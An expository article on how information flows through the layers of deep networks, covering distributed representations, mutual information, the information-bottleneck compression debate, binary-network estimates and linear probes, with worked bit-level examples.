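# Information flow across the layers of deep networks and how distributed representations encode concepts

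## Layers, units, concepts and the measurement of information

A deep neural network is a function that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word, by passing it through a sequence of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and computes a new list from it. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numerical strengths of its internal connections, until the outputs are right on a large set of examples. What the middle layers compute is a by-product of this training, and nobody decides in advance what their numbers should stand for, so anyone who wants to know how the network reached an answer has to work backwards from those numbers.

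Many of the tools for studying information flow in deep networks come from two older fields, information theory and statistical physics. Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948 to study messages sent over noisy channels, measures in bits how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Statistical physics describes how large collections of simple parts behave as a whole, so it can be applied to a layer with thousands of numbers in it.

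### What a layer computes

Each number in a layer is a unit, or neuron. The vector of all these numbers for one input is the layer's representation of that input, so a layer of d units maps every input to a point in d-dimensional space.

Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, described a network small enough to follow step by step. It had to complete statements about two family trees, one English and one Italian, with 24 people in total. Given "Colin" and "has-aunt", for example, it had to pick out Colin's two aunts. Each unit j above the input layer computed a weighted sum of the units below it, x_j = Σ_i w_ji y_i, where y_i is the value of unit i and w_ji is the weight of the connection from i to j. It then squashed that sum into the range from 0 to 1 using y_j = 1/(1 + e^(−x_j)). The input layer had one unit for each person and one for each of 12 relationships.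 The next layer had six units for the person and six for the relationship, followed by a layer of 12 units, a layer of six, and an output layer of 24, one for each person. Current networks are much larger and mostly use other nonlinear functions, but they still alternate these with weighted sums.

In a plain chain like this one, each layer replaces the output of the layer below. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, each layer adds to that output instead. A transformer cuts a text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each token into a vector, its embedding. A layer that receives the vector h outputs h + F(h), where F is the function the layer computes. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the original embedding and everything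 the layers so far have added. Layer 20 can therefore use what layer 3 added, unless a layer in between has subtracted it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of such subtraction in units whose output weights point nearly opposite to their input weights. Room in the stream is probably scarce, because halfway up a 50-layer transformer, by their count, the layers below contain about a hundred times as many units as the stream has dimensions.

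The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special status. Ignoring normalisation steps, if we rotated the whole space and adjusted every weight matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, the model would behave exactly as before.

### Entropy, mutual information and a three-bit example

The entropy of a random variable X is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). It is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions needed to determine the value of X. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin with two heads 0 bits, and eight equally likely outcomes 3 bits.

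Mutual information compares the joint distribution of two variables with what it would be if they were independent:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

The mutual information between X and Y equals H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. It is never negative, is zero only when the variables are independent, captures nonlinear relationships that correlation misses, and stays the same under any invertible recoding of either variable (Shwartz-Ziv, 2021, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*).

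An input X might consist of three independent fair bits, b₁, b₂ and b₃, with the first bit as its label Y, so H(X) = 3 bits and H(Y) = 1 bit. The first layer, T₁, keeps b₁ and b₂, and the second layer, T₂, keeps only b₁.

T₁ leaves only b₃ unknown, so I(X;T₁) = 3 − 1 = 2 bits. The long formula gives the same result. Each of the eight inputs occurs together with its value of T₁ with probability 1/8, while independence would give 1/8 × 1/4 = 1/32. The ratio is 4 in all eight cases, and its base-2 logarithm is 2. T₁ also contains the label, so no uncertainty about Y remains and I(Y;T₁) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

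| State | Contents | Bits about the input | Bits about the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input X | b₁, b₂, b₃ | 3 | 1 |
| First layer T₁ | b₁, b₂ | 2 | 1 |
| Second layer T₂ | b₁ | 1 | 1 |

Plotting the last two columns against each other gives an information plane. The second layer discards half of the information the first layer kept, but none of the information about the label. If it had kept b₂ instead, it would still hold 1 bit about the input but 0 bits about the label, and no later layer could predict the label better than chance.

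### Why later layers cannot add information

That last remark is a case of the data-processing inequality. If C depends on A only through B, the three form a Markov chain A → B → C, and I(A;B) ≥ I(A;C). The proof starts from I(A;B,C), the information that B and C together hold about A. This equals I(A;B), because C adds nothing about A once B is known. It also equals I(A;C) + I(A;B|C), and the second term cannot be negative.

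In a network, the theorem means that both columns of the table fall or stay level with depth, whatever the weights are, so depth can't create information about the label. *Before the Choice* (2026), a paper on how language models represent upcoming choices, therefore examines how existing information comes to be organised and used, and explicitly does not search the hidden states for knowledge that the complete input lacks.

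The condition on the chain is easy to break by accident. T₂ must depend on the input only through T₁, so T₁ has to include everything the next layer can use. In a residual network, T₁ must therefore be the residual stream. Measuring only the layers' separate outputs F(h) can produce an apparent gain in information, because one layer's output may omit something that the stream carried past it. In a transformer, T₁ must also cover all token positions at once, because attention combines information across positions. *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination* (2026) states in a lemma that normalisation and the MLP blocks (the transformer's ordinary layers of units) treat each position separately, while attention computes its update at one position as a sum over all the positions visible from there.

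Suppose a text consists of two tokens, a and b, which are independent fair bits, and the label is a. Before any attention, the vector at the second position depends only on b and holds 0 bits about the label. An attention head, one of the parallel units of attention in a layer, then copies a to the second position, which now holds 1 bit. The two positions together hold 1 bit both before and after the copying. So information about the label at the last position may well increase with depth, and in a model that predicts the next word from that position, it generally has to. The copying can also be indirect. *InversionView* (2024), which reads the contents of an internal vector by finding the inputs that lead to nearly the same vector, found a first-layer head that passed on information about a digit by not attending to it.

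### Concepts, and local and distributed codes

For measurement, a concept is a property of the input that people can name and label, such as "striped", "past tense" or "positive sentiment". It sorts inputs into those that have the property and those that lack it, so it can be treated as a random variable C. I(C;T) is then well defined for every layer T and cannot exceed H(C). A property of half the inputs has an entropy of 1 bit, while a property of one input in a hundred has only 0.08 bits, so a layer may hold "little information" about a rare concept simply because the concept has little entropy.

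Hinton proposed describing a unit by the set of inputs that activate it. If the inputs represent people, one specifies the people for whom the unit is active rather than asking whether its activity means "old". This avoids the question of whether the network really understands old age. It is then a factual question whether the unit divides the inputs in a way that people have a word for.

*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) contrasts two ways a layer might hold a concept. In a local representation, each entity has its own unit. In a distributed representation, each entity is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit helps represent many entities.

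Neuroscientists know the first scheme through the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical neuron that responds only to one's grandmother. According to *The Value of Failure in Science*, the name began as a joke Jerome Lettvin told students at MIT in 1969, about a fictional surgeon who cured a patient by cutting out the cells for the patient's mother and then went on to study grandmother cells. Decades later, recordings from epilepsy patients revealed what seemed to be such a cell, a neuron that fired for pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* reports that the same neuron also fired for her co-star Lisa Kudrow. On a strict definition, which *An extension of the localist representation theory* quotes from the psychologist Bowers, a local unit codes for one familiar thing and contributes directly to nothing else. A single second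 response is therefore enough to disqualify a neuron, and it is hard to confirm that any neuron meets the definition because experimenters cannot test it with every picture.

In the three-bit example, a local code needs eight units to represent the eight inputs, each on one-eighth of the time, while a distributed code needs only three, each on half the time. A unit that is on with probability p has an entropy of −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p), which is about 0.54 bits for each local unit and 1 bit for each distributed unit. Both codes hold the same 3 bits about the input, and an invertible recoding converts one into the other, so mutual information for the layer as a whole cannot be used to distinguish them.

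For continuous features the saving can be much larger. Hinton and colleagues considered n units that each respond to any point within a radius r in a k-dimensional feature space, and found that accuracy grows as n·r^(k−1). Doubling the radius for a six-dimensional feature therefore makes the code 32 times as accurate, although every single unit has become vaguer. The trick works only while few features are active at once. Crowd them together and the pattern no longer settles which combination is there. (Sparse activity is also what permits superposition, the packing of more features into a layer than it has units.)

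Distributed codes generalise without extra machinery, which can help or hurt. If a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, the change in its weights also affects gorillas, because the two animals have similar patterns. Damage also affects distributed codes differently from local ones. Hinton and colleagues trained a network with 20 intermediate units to map 20 letter strings to meanings, which it did correctly 99.9% of the time. With one unit removed, it made 140 errors in 10,000 tests, typically spread over several words, whereas a local code would have lost one word entirely. In 83 of those errors, the network produced the exact meaning of another word.

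Hinton's family-tree network ended up in between. Of its six units for the person, one mostly separated English from Italian, one tracked generation and one tracked the branch of the family. None encoded sex, which Hinton thought was probably because the relationship word already determines the sex of the answer. Inspecting the units one by one doesn't show whether the six together still determine a person's sex.

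Lecture slides from the University of Toronto define "distributed" as a many-to-many relation between two descriptions, such as concepts and neurons. Whether a representation is distributed therefore depends on which units one counts. In a residual stream, where any rotation leaves behaviour unchanged, a concept can lie on one coordinate in one coordinate system and be spread over thousands in another.

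### Present, readable, used

Saying that a layer "encodes" the tense of a verb can mean three things. It can mean that the information is present, so the mutual information I(C;T) between the tense C and the layer's activations T is above zero. It can mean that a particular decoder can read the information out. It can also mean that later layers use the information, so changing it would change the output.

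The three-bit example shows the difference between them. Suppose the first layer instead stored b₂ and a bit that is 1 when b₁ and b₂ differ. The label would still be fully present, since the two stored bits determine b₁, but a linear decoder, which compares a weighted sum of the units with a threshold, would get at most three of the four cases right. The original first layer stores b₁ and b₂ as they are. The simplest decoder can read b₂ from it perfectly, but the network does not use b₂, because flipping it does not change the second layer.

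*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that a decoder-only transformer (the usual kind of language model, in which each position receives no information from later ones) gives different prompts different final vectors at the last token, with probability one. The proof assumes smooth activation functions, randomly drawn initial weights and a finite number of training steps. In exact arithmetic, the final vector therefore determines the whole prompt, including every property the model doesn't use. Nikolaou and colleagues acknowledge that coarse rounding can break this guarantee, but they found no two prompts with the same vector in billions of comparisons across six models.

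Their algorithm recovers the prompt by trying candidate tokens one position at a time, and it needs the vectors at all positions. They leave efficient recovery from the last vector alone to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) likewise describes a problem with a single correct answer that is difficult to compute.

Readability also depends on how the experimenter defines the label. Researchers usually measure readability with a probe, a small model trained to predict a property from a frozen network's representations. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) discusses a network that predicts legal moves in a board game. A linear probe can read much of the board when squares are labeled "mine" or "theirs" instead of black or white. To test whether the network uses this information, which the probe does not show, researchers then altered the internal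 board state, and the evidence is that the predicted moves changed to match.

A good probe score may reflect what *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls "leftover" information from earlier processing, which no later step uses. Even a representation that preserves everything relevant does not by itself guarantee accurate predictions. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (Chedid, 2026) splits a model's excess prediction error into the information that the representation lost and the error of the final prediction step, which may misuse the information that remains.

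Within a single model, how well a probe can decode a concept from internal vectors can differ in either direction from how much those vectors affect the output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers that count objects, using probes and patching, which replaces an internal vector with one from a different run. In the final layer, probes recovered the count accurately from the vectors at the objects' positions, but patching those vectors did not affect the answer. In the middle layers, patching flipped the answer even though probes recovered little about the count. It remains unclear whether the middle-layer vectors carry the count itself or an intermediate signal that later layers turn into a count, because patching alone cannot distinguish the two.

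## Mutual information between layers, inputs and labels

In the three-bit example, the second layer kept b₁ and dropped b₂, so it held all the information the label required and nothing else. The information bottleneck is a criterion that scores such representations highly. Naftali Tishby and colleagues proposed it in 1999 as a general method for summarising data, and *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle* (Tishby and Zaslavsky, 2015) applied it to the layers of a deep network.

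### The bottleneck objective

A representation T of an input X with label Y gets the score

I(X;T) − β I(T;Y)

and the lowest score is best. The number β is the price, in bits about the input, that one is willing to pay for a bit about the label. At β = 2, the raw three-bit input scores 3 − 2 = 1, the first layer scores 2 − 2 = 0 and the second layer scores 1 − 2 = −1. A constant that ignores the input scores 0. The second layer wins here and at every other β above 1, while the constant wins below 1. If the input leaves the label partly uncertain, the best representation changes more gradually with β. The optima then trace a curve across the information plane, and no representation can lie beyond it.

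Tishby and Zaslavsky used a bound to argue that a low score should help a network generalise, meaning perform well on examples it has never seen. If a representation can take K different values and there are n training examples, the information about the label measured on those examples may be off by an amount of order K·|Y|/√n, where |Y| is the number of labels. K is roughly 2 to the power I(X;T), so each bit of compression halves K, and a quarter of the examples then suffice for the same guarantee. Their conclusion that compression is necessary for generalisation is stronger than the argument supports, because the bound describes the worst case and the actual error can be small even when the bound is loose.

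Tishby and Zaslavsky saw no reason to believe existing training algorithms would reach the optimum. They also noted that getting close to it requires randomness in the step from one layer to the next, which ordinary networks lack.

### Two phases on a 12-bit task

*Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, 2017) measured where the layers of real networks lie in the information plane. Each input had 12 bits, one for each of 12 points spread evenly over a sphere, giving 4,096 equally likely patterns. Rotating the sphere did not change the label, so the patterns fell into 64 groups, and at most log₂ 64 = 6 of the input's 12 bits of information could matter to the label. The labels were slightly random, so the input carried 0.99 bits of information about them.

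The network was small, with layers of 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 units. Its units used the tanh function, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained 50 copies from different random starting weights by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after each small random batch of examples. To estimate the information, they divided each unit's range into 30 equal bins and recorded which patterns fell into each combination of bins.

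In the first few hundred epochs (passes through the training data), called the fitting phase, the layers gained information about the label. Over the thousands of epochs that followed, they lost information about the input, although nothing in the training objective required this. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby called this the compression phase and suggested that it largely explains why deep networks don't overfit (learn chance features of their training examples).

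They attributed compression to the randomness of training. Early on, the gradients from different batches point in largely the same direction. After about 350 epochs, the variation between these gradients exceeds their mean, and the weights move randomly among settings that keep the training error low. They argued that this random movement maximises H(X|T), the remaining uncertainty about the input, and so minimises I(X;T).

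They used the same idea to explain why depth helps. If removing n units of information by random wandering took eⁿ steps, one layer removing six units would need about 403 steps, while six layers removing one unit each would need about 16 in total. In their experiments, networks with one hidden layer still did poorly after 10,000 epochs, whereas networks with six passed all the relevant information to the output within 400.

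One of their results complicates the link between compression and generalisation. When they trained on only 5% of the patterns, the compression phase also removed information about the label, and they attributed the overfitting largely to compression.

They also argued that interpreting single units in such networks can be meaningless, because a huge number of different networks perform almost equally well. The information plane is poor evidence for this, since a local code and a distributed code for the same inputs can fall at the same point on the plane.

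### Why the exact values do not move

Suppose X is a random number between 0 and 1 and a layer computes T = X/2. Anyone who knows T can recover every binary digit of X. X has infinitely many digits, each worth one bit, so I(X;T) is infinite. In terms of entropies, I(X;T) = h(T) − h(T|X), where h is the version of entropy for continuous variables and can be negative. Once X is known, T has no spread, so h(T|X) is minus infinity. Geiger (2020), in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, cites a proof that I(X;T) is also infinite for tanh and several other common activation functions.

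With a finite list of inputs the value is finite but still tells us nothing. A tanh network with almost any setting of its weights gives different inputs different vectors, so each layer identifies the input completely. For 4,096 equally likely patterns, every layer holds log₂ 4,096 = 12 bits before, during and after training. (The uniqueness result of Nikolaou and colleagues for language models is of the same kind.)

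Each layer's mutual information with the label is also constant, because a layer that identifies the input holds all the information the input has about the label, or about any concept. In exact arithmetic, all the layers of such a network are therefore at the same point in the information plane, and neither depth nor training moves them. The curves that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby plotted must come from the binning of activations.

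### What the estimators measure instead

A single unit can show the effect. If its values spread evenly over 30 bins, the binned unit has log₂ 30 = 4.9 bits of entropy. If training then increases the weights until half the inputs land in the lowest bin and half in the highest, the entropy falls to 1 bit. The unit itself has lost no information, because values such as tanh(5) = 0.99991 and tanh(6) = 0.99999 are still different even though they fall in the same bin.

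The result therefore depends on the size of the bins relative to the spacing of the points. Geiger illustrates this with 512 inputs in four equal classes. With very small bins, each input falls in its own bin and the estimate is log₂ 512 = 9 bits. Bins that each hold one class give 2 bits, and a single bin that holds everything gives 0 bits. Shrinking the whole representation has the same effect as enlarging the bins.

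Another way to get a finite number is to pretend that the layer is noisy and study T = h + Z, where h is the layer's actual output and Z is random noise of a chosen size. The estimate then measures how well one could tell the inputs apart through that noise. Kernel density estimators do this by placing a small Gaussian cloud around the vector of each of P inputs. The version that Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, used gives an upper bound on the information:

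−(1/P) Σᵢ log₂ [ (1/P) Σⱼ exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²) ]

Here hᵢ is the vector for input i and σ is the width of the cloud. If all the vectors are far apart, only the term j = i contributes appreciably to the inner sum, and the formula gives log₂ P. If they all coincide, it gives 0. The vectors enter the formula only through the distances between them, as they do in nearest-neighbour estimators, which calculate the entropy from each vector's distance to its neighbours.

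Variational estimators instead train a second network to tighten a bound on the mutual information. When the true value is infinite, a finite lower bound mostly reflects how much information the second network extracts. The next section defines usable information, which makes this dependence on the decoder explicit.

These substitutes lose the properties that made mutual information attractive. For example, if a linear unit h = wX has a standard Gaussian input and noise of variance 1 is added to h, the mutual information between X and the noisy h is ½ log₂(1 + w²), which is 0.5 bits at w = 1 and 3.3 bits at w = 10. But dividing the next layer's weight by ten exactly cancels the increase in w, so both networks compute the same function and generalise identically.

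The data-processing inequality can also fail, because the analyst adds fresh noise to each layer's clean output. It would hold if the noise added to one layer passed through to the next. A plot that shows more information in a later layer than in an earlier one is therefore not evidence that the network gained information.

### Compression depends on the activation function

In work first presented in 2018, Saxe and colleagues reproduced the two phases with the original code, then replaced tanh with ReLU, which outputs 0 for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. The compression phase disappeared from the ReLU layers. The team also found this difference between tanh and ReLU in larger networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, using the kernel estimator, and on the original task using a nearest-neighbour estimator.

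A single unit with a Gaussian input explains most of this. As the weight of a tanh unit grows from zero, its outputs first spread over more bins and then collect in the two end bins, so the mutual information estimate rises and then falls to about 1 bit. A ReLU unit maps half the inputs to zero and spreads the rest over a widening range, so its estimate keeps rising. Tanh networks usually start with small weights and have to enlarge them, because tanh is almost linear near zero and a network of linear units can only compute a linear function.

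The choice of bins matters just as much. When Saxe and colleagues made the bins narrower towards the ends of the tanh range, most layers of the same network no longer compressed. When they used the computer's full precision, most layers stayed at 12 bits throughout.

They also tested whether random wandering of the weights causes compression. Full-batch gradient descent has no random wandering because it uses all the examples at every step, but tanh networks trained this way compressed about as much as before. ReLU networks went through the same change from consistent to noisy gradients without compressing. The theoretical argument also has a gap, because even though random wandering may maximise the entropy of the weights across many training runs, it doesn't follow that the layer in any one run leaves as much uncertainty as possible about the input.

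Saxe and colleagues found that networks could either generalise well or overfit, whether or not they compressed. This is evidence against compression being necessary for generalisation, at least as these estimators measure compression.

Saxe and colleagues trained a linear network on 100 inputs, of which only 30 affected the answer. The network's information about the other 70 rose at first and then fell, while its information about all 100 together showed no compression. The fall happened during fitting, not in a later phase. Networks can therefore discard information a task doesn't need without this showing in a single measure of the whole input. For anyone interested in concepts, it is useful to measure the relevant and irrelevant parts separately, as this study did.

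### Noisy networks and clusters

Binning and imaginary noise come from the analyst, not the network. In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) made noise part of the network by adding Gaussian noise to every hidden unit, both during and after training. I(X;T) is then finite and the data-processing inequality holds. On MNIST, networks made about 50 validation errors both without noise and with noise of standard deviation 0.05, but about 2,200 with noise of standard deviation 0.5.

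One study followed a single noisy tanh unit with four possible inputs: −3, −1 and 1 in one class and 3 in the other. At first the weight is zero and all four outputs coincide. As the weight grows, the outputs separate, and if the inputs are equally likely, the unit can carry up to 2 bits. The outputs for the first class then merge near −1, one after another, as the noise makes them indistinguishable. The information drops with each merger, until only the 0.81 bits of entropy in the class label remain.

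The original 12-bit network showed the same thing on a larger scale. In its fifth layer, the information rose until epoch 28 as the vectors spread out, then dropped from about epoch 80, when vectors of the same class began to cluster. A constraint that kept the weight matrices close to orthonormal stopped most units from saturating. Clustering and compression then largely disappeared, and test accuracy was 98% instead of 97%. In the unconstrained network, the test loss started rising at about epoch 3,200 while two layers were still compressing.

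A purely linear version of the network also compressed when its vectors formed clusters, so compression does not require saturation. However, clusters do not always show up as compression. With strong noise, the members of a class are indistinguishable from the start, so drawing them closer together does not lower the information, which can instead rise as the classes move apart.

Goldfeld and colleagues concluded that earlier studies of noiseless networks had measured clustering. They found that binned entropy follows the same trends as the true mutual information in noisy networks, though the values differ. Binned entropy stops working as a measure of clustering in wide layers. In a convolutional network trained on MNIST, two bins per unit were enough to give almost all of 10,000 images a unique combination of bins, so the estimate stayed near its maximum of 13.3 bits. Distances between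 activation vectors still showed the classes separating, as discussed in a later section.

Even for these small networks, the theoretical guarantee required 4 billion samples to keep the measurement error to about 10% of the plotted range. Goldfeld and colleagues used 4 million after checking that more samples did not change the result.

### Layer entropies from statistical physics

In *Entropy and mutual information in models of deep neural networks* (2018), Gabrié, Manoel and colleagues avoided sampling for wide layers by borrowing a calculation from the physics of disordered materials. A layer's entropy involves a sum over all its possible states, and a layer of 1,000 on-off units has 2^1,000 of them. Physicists face a similar sum, Z, when they study magnets whose atoms interact with random strengths. They need the average of ln Z over those strengths, which is hard to compute. The average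 of Zⁿ is easier when n is a whole number, because Zⁿ describes n copies, or replicas, of the same magnet. The replica method computes this average for whole n and then takes the limit as n goes to zero, using ln Z = lim (Zⁿ − 1)/n. The step from whole numbers to zero has no general proof, and Gabrié and colleagues call the method heuristic.

In a network, the random weights take the place of the random interactions. For layer ℓ, the method replaces the enormous sum with a search for the stationary points of a function of 4ℓ variables. Evaluating this function requires only one- or two-dimensional integrals. Gabrié and colleagues proved the formula for two nonlinear layers with independent Gaussian weights.

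The formula assumes very wide layers and weight matrices that are random and independent of one another. Training normally destroys that independence, so they wrote each weight matrix as a product USV, kept the random rotations U and V fixed, and trained only the diagonal matrix S. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this leaves 1,000 adjustable numbers instead of a million. In linear networks, where the exact answer can be computed, the formula remained correct throughout training. They assumed it would also remain correct in nonlinear networks.

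Their networks ran without noise, so they still had to assume a small amount of it in the calculation, a choice they describe as somewhat arbitrary. The method makes it possible to estimate information in wide layers, but researchers must still decide which finite quantity to estimate. On their synthetic tasks, they found the relationship between compression and generalisation "elusive".

### Replies and the balance of evidence

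Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had pointed out in the 2017 paper that, without noise, mutual information can't distinguish a simple rule from a random one, because its value stays the same when the input patterns are shuffled. A little noise makes similar inputs easy to confuse, so the measurement reflects the geometry of the problem. Saxe and colleagues accept that such a quantity can describe how complex a representation is. They object that the networks in question contain no such noise, so nobody knows whether robustness to it is related to generalisation.

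Shwartz-Ziv maintained the two-phase account in his 2021 thesis and added a bound relating the amount of compression to the time it takes. He also acknowledged drawbacks of the framework, among them that it assumes full knowledge of the joint distribution of inputs and labels and does not address the prediction of unseen patterns. With Alex Alemi, he studied infinite collections of infinitely wide networks, for which many of the quantities can be calculated. He reports that compression contributed to generalisation in this family. However, Geiger's review lists a study by the same pair among those that found no compression and argued against a causal link between compression and generalisation.

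That review covers 20 studies. Its table lists six that observed compression, five that did not and nine with mixed results. Six studies argued against the claim that compression causes generalisation, two argued for it and one did both. The studies used different estimators, so these counts don't all address the same question. Geiger judged the evidence for a causal link less convincing than the evidence against it, and proposed interpreting the plane geometrically, as showing vectors shrinking or clustering during training. He also classed information planes with the tools that help experts understand training, separate from those that explain individual decisions to users. Each point in the plane is an average over all inputs, so it can't be used to explain why a network gave a particular answer.

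### Binary networks, where the information is finite

If every unit can only be 0 or 1, a layer has finitely many states, so I(X;T) is finite without bins or added noise. In *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, Nothnagel and Geiger (2026) used such networks to re-examine whether compression happens and whether it helps. The layers are deterministic, so I(X;T) equals the entropy H(T), which they estimated by counting how often each pattern of zeros and ones occurred.

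The number of examples N needed for counting grows about as fast as (k/log k)², where k = 2ᵈ is the number of possible patterns in a layer of d binary units. Ten units have 1,024 patterns and need roughly (1,024/10)² ≈ 10,500 examples, about the size of a standard image test set. The 800 or so test patterns of the 12-bit task are enough for seven units. With too few examples, the estimate is too low, and it eventually levels off at log₂ N because every example shows a different pattern. Nothnagel and Geiger demonstrated this with 1,000 samples of independent random bits. Their estimates began to fall short at seven or eight bits and levelled off near log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10, however many bits they added.

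Nothnagel and Geiger ran 125 experiments three times each, producing 375 trained networks. The tasks were the 12-bit problem, MNIST, FashionMNIST (small images of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs of objects). The networks differed in shape and in weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. They measured compression as the drop from a layer's highest estimate to its average over the last 50 epochs, divided by the highest estimate. A layer that peaked at 8 bits and ended at 6 would have a compression of 25%.

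All the experiments showed some compression, and a large majority scored 25% or more. In one MNIST network, the entropy of the last hidden layer ended only slightly above log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, which suggests that its patterns had mostly collapsed to one per digit. In a FashionMNIST network, the entropy of the last hidden layer fell at first and then rose back to that of the layer before it. A deterministic layer with the same entropy as its input only relabels the patterns it receives, so this layer had probably become redundant.

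More compression did not reliably go with higher accuracy. The table gives the rank correlation between the information in the last hidden layer and accuracy on held-out examples. A negative value means that accuracy tended to be higher when the layer was more compressed.

| Network | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide first layer, then narrow layers | −0.76 | −0.36 | |
| Small network | 0.38 | 0.77 | |
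| Narrowing to a bottleneck | 0.68 | 0.86 | |
| Narrowing and widening again | 0.78 | 0.60 | |
| LeNet5 (convolutional) | −0.57 | −0.29* | −0.64 |
| LeNet5, smaller | | | −0.26* |
| LeNet5, varied widths | | | 0.49 |

*Not statistically significant.*

On the 12-bit task where the theory began, the correlation was between 0.50 and 0.60 in all four hidden layers, so more compressed layers went with lower accuracy, though two of the layers were too wide for a reliable estimate. Nothnagel and Geiger suggest that a layer can have low entropy because it dropped irrelevant detail or because it failed to learn the task, and the entropy alone isn't enough to tell which. This doesn't account for some networks in which stronger weight decay increased the information in the layer, a result that surprised them and that they leave unexplained.

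Their measure of compression is crude, since it is positive whenever the peak comes before the end of training. In all the networks they illustrate, the peak came in the first epoch, whereas the binned estimates for ordinary networks first rise. This is probably because small random initial weights produce random patterns of zeros and ones in a binary network, but in an ordinary network they produce values near zero that fill only a few bins.

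The sampling limits also cast doubt on earlier studies. One estimated the information in layers of 20 binary units from 60,000 images. Such a layer has about a million possible patterns and, by the same rule, would need nearly 3 billion examples. Another study used units with 8-bit values, and Nothnagel and Geiger calculate that a layer of eight such units would need about 10³⁵ examples. They expect better estimators to work for slightly wider layers, but not for networks of the size now in use.

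## What a decoder can read from each layer

Exact mutual information is infeasible to compute for most layers of realistic width, and it would not show how hard the information is to extract. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, illustrate the difference between the amount of information and its accessibility by comparing a photograph of a lion with a printout of the image as hexadecimal code. The printout holds more information, but a person can quickly recognize the lion only in the photograph. Their linear probes measure how much of a layer's information a very simple decoder can extract.

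### Linear probes

To probe a layer, researchers freeze the network, run labelled inputs through it and store the layer's vector h for each input. The probe computes softmax(Wh + b), where W has a row of weights for each class, b has a constant for each class, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. Training adjusts only W and b to minimise the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the probe gives to the correct class. This loss is convex in W and b, so training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. Researchers then test the probe on examples it wasn't trained on.

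Alain and Bengio probed ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet's 1,000 categories of photographs. The probe's error was 99% at the input, 94% after the first of 16 residual blocks, 62% after the eleventh and 31% after the last. It rose only once, from 76% to 77%. Training requires the classes to be linearly separable only at the last layer, so the steady improvement before that is a by-product. Alain and Bengio did not claim to know why it is so regular.

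Some of the improvement may come from the later probes having more inputs. Averaging each channel (the output of one filter) over all positions in the image kept the probes small, but it left 256 numbers after the first block and 2,048 after the last.

A good probe score doesn't show that the network has learned anything. In a small MNIST network with random weights, the probe's error fell from 8% to 2% across the layers, mostly because of the first ReLU.

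Probes can find faults that don't show up in the training loss. Alain and Bengio built a 128-layer network with a connection that bypassed the first half. The network trained successfully, but probes showed that the bypassed layers carried no useful signal.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this kind of measurement into a definition. Choose a family V of decoders, for example all linear probes. The usable information that a representation T provides about a label Y is

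I_V(T → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|T)

H_V(Y|T) is the lowest expected loss that decoders in V can reach or approach when given T, and H_V(Y) is the lowest without T. Usable information is the difference, H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|T). It is never negative because V must include decoders that ignore T. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information.

Suppose there are ten equally common classes, so guessing without the representation has a loss of log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits per example. If a linear probe has a held-out loss of 1.2 bits at one layer and 0.4 bits at a later one, the usable information is 3.32 − 1.2 = 2.12 bits at the earlier layer and 3.32 − 0.4 = 2.92 bits at the later one. The geometric mean of the probability the probe assigns to the correct class rises from 2^(−1.2) ≈ 0.44 to 2^(−0.4) ≈ 0.76.

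The extra 0.8 bits were already present in the earlier layer. A linear probe can't extract more than the mutual information between a layer and the class, so the later layer must hold at least 2.92 bits about the class (ignoring sampling error). By the data-processing inequality, the earlier layer must hold at least as much as the later one, so at least 0.8 bits of its information were in a form that the linear probe could not use.

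In the scrambled version of the three-bit example, the layer stores b₂ and a bit c that is 1 when b₁ and b₂ differ. Whichever label is correct, each stored bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so a linear probe does best by giving both labels probability ½ in every case, for a loss of 1 bit. The usable information is therefore zero, even though a linear rule can get three of the four cases right.

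The next layer could have two ReLU units, u = max(0, b₂ + c) and v = max(0, b₂ + c − 1):

| b₂ | c | u | v | Label b₁ = u − 2v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A linear probe on u and v can read the label perfectly, so the usable information has risen from 0 bits to 1. The layer has also merged the two middle rows, which lowers its mutual information with the stored bits from 2 bits to 1.5. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. It contains all the information in the original, but hardly anyone can use it until a computation decrypts it.

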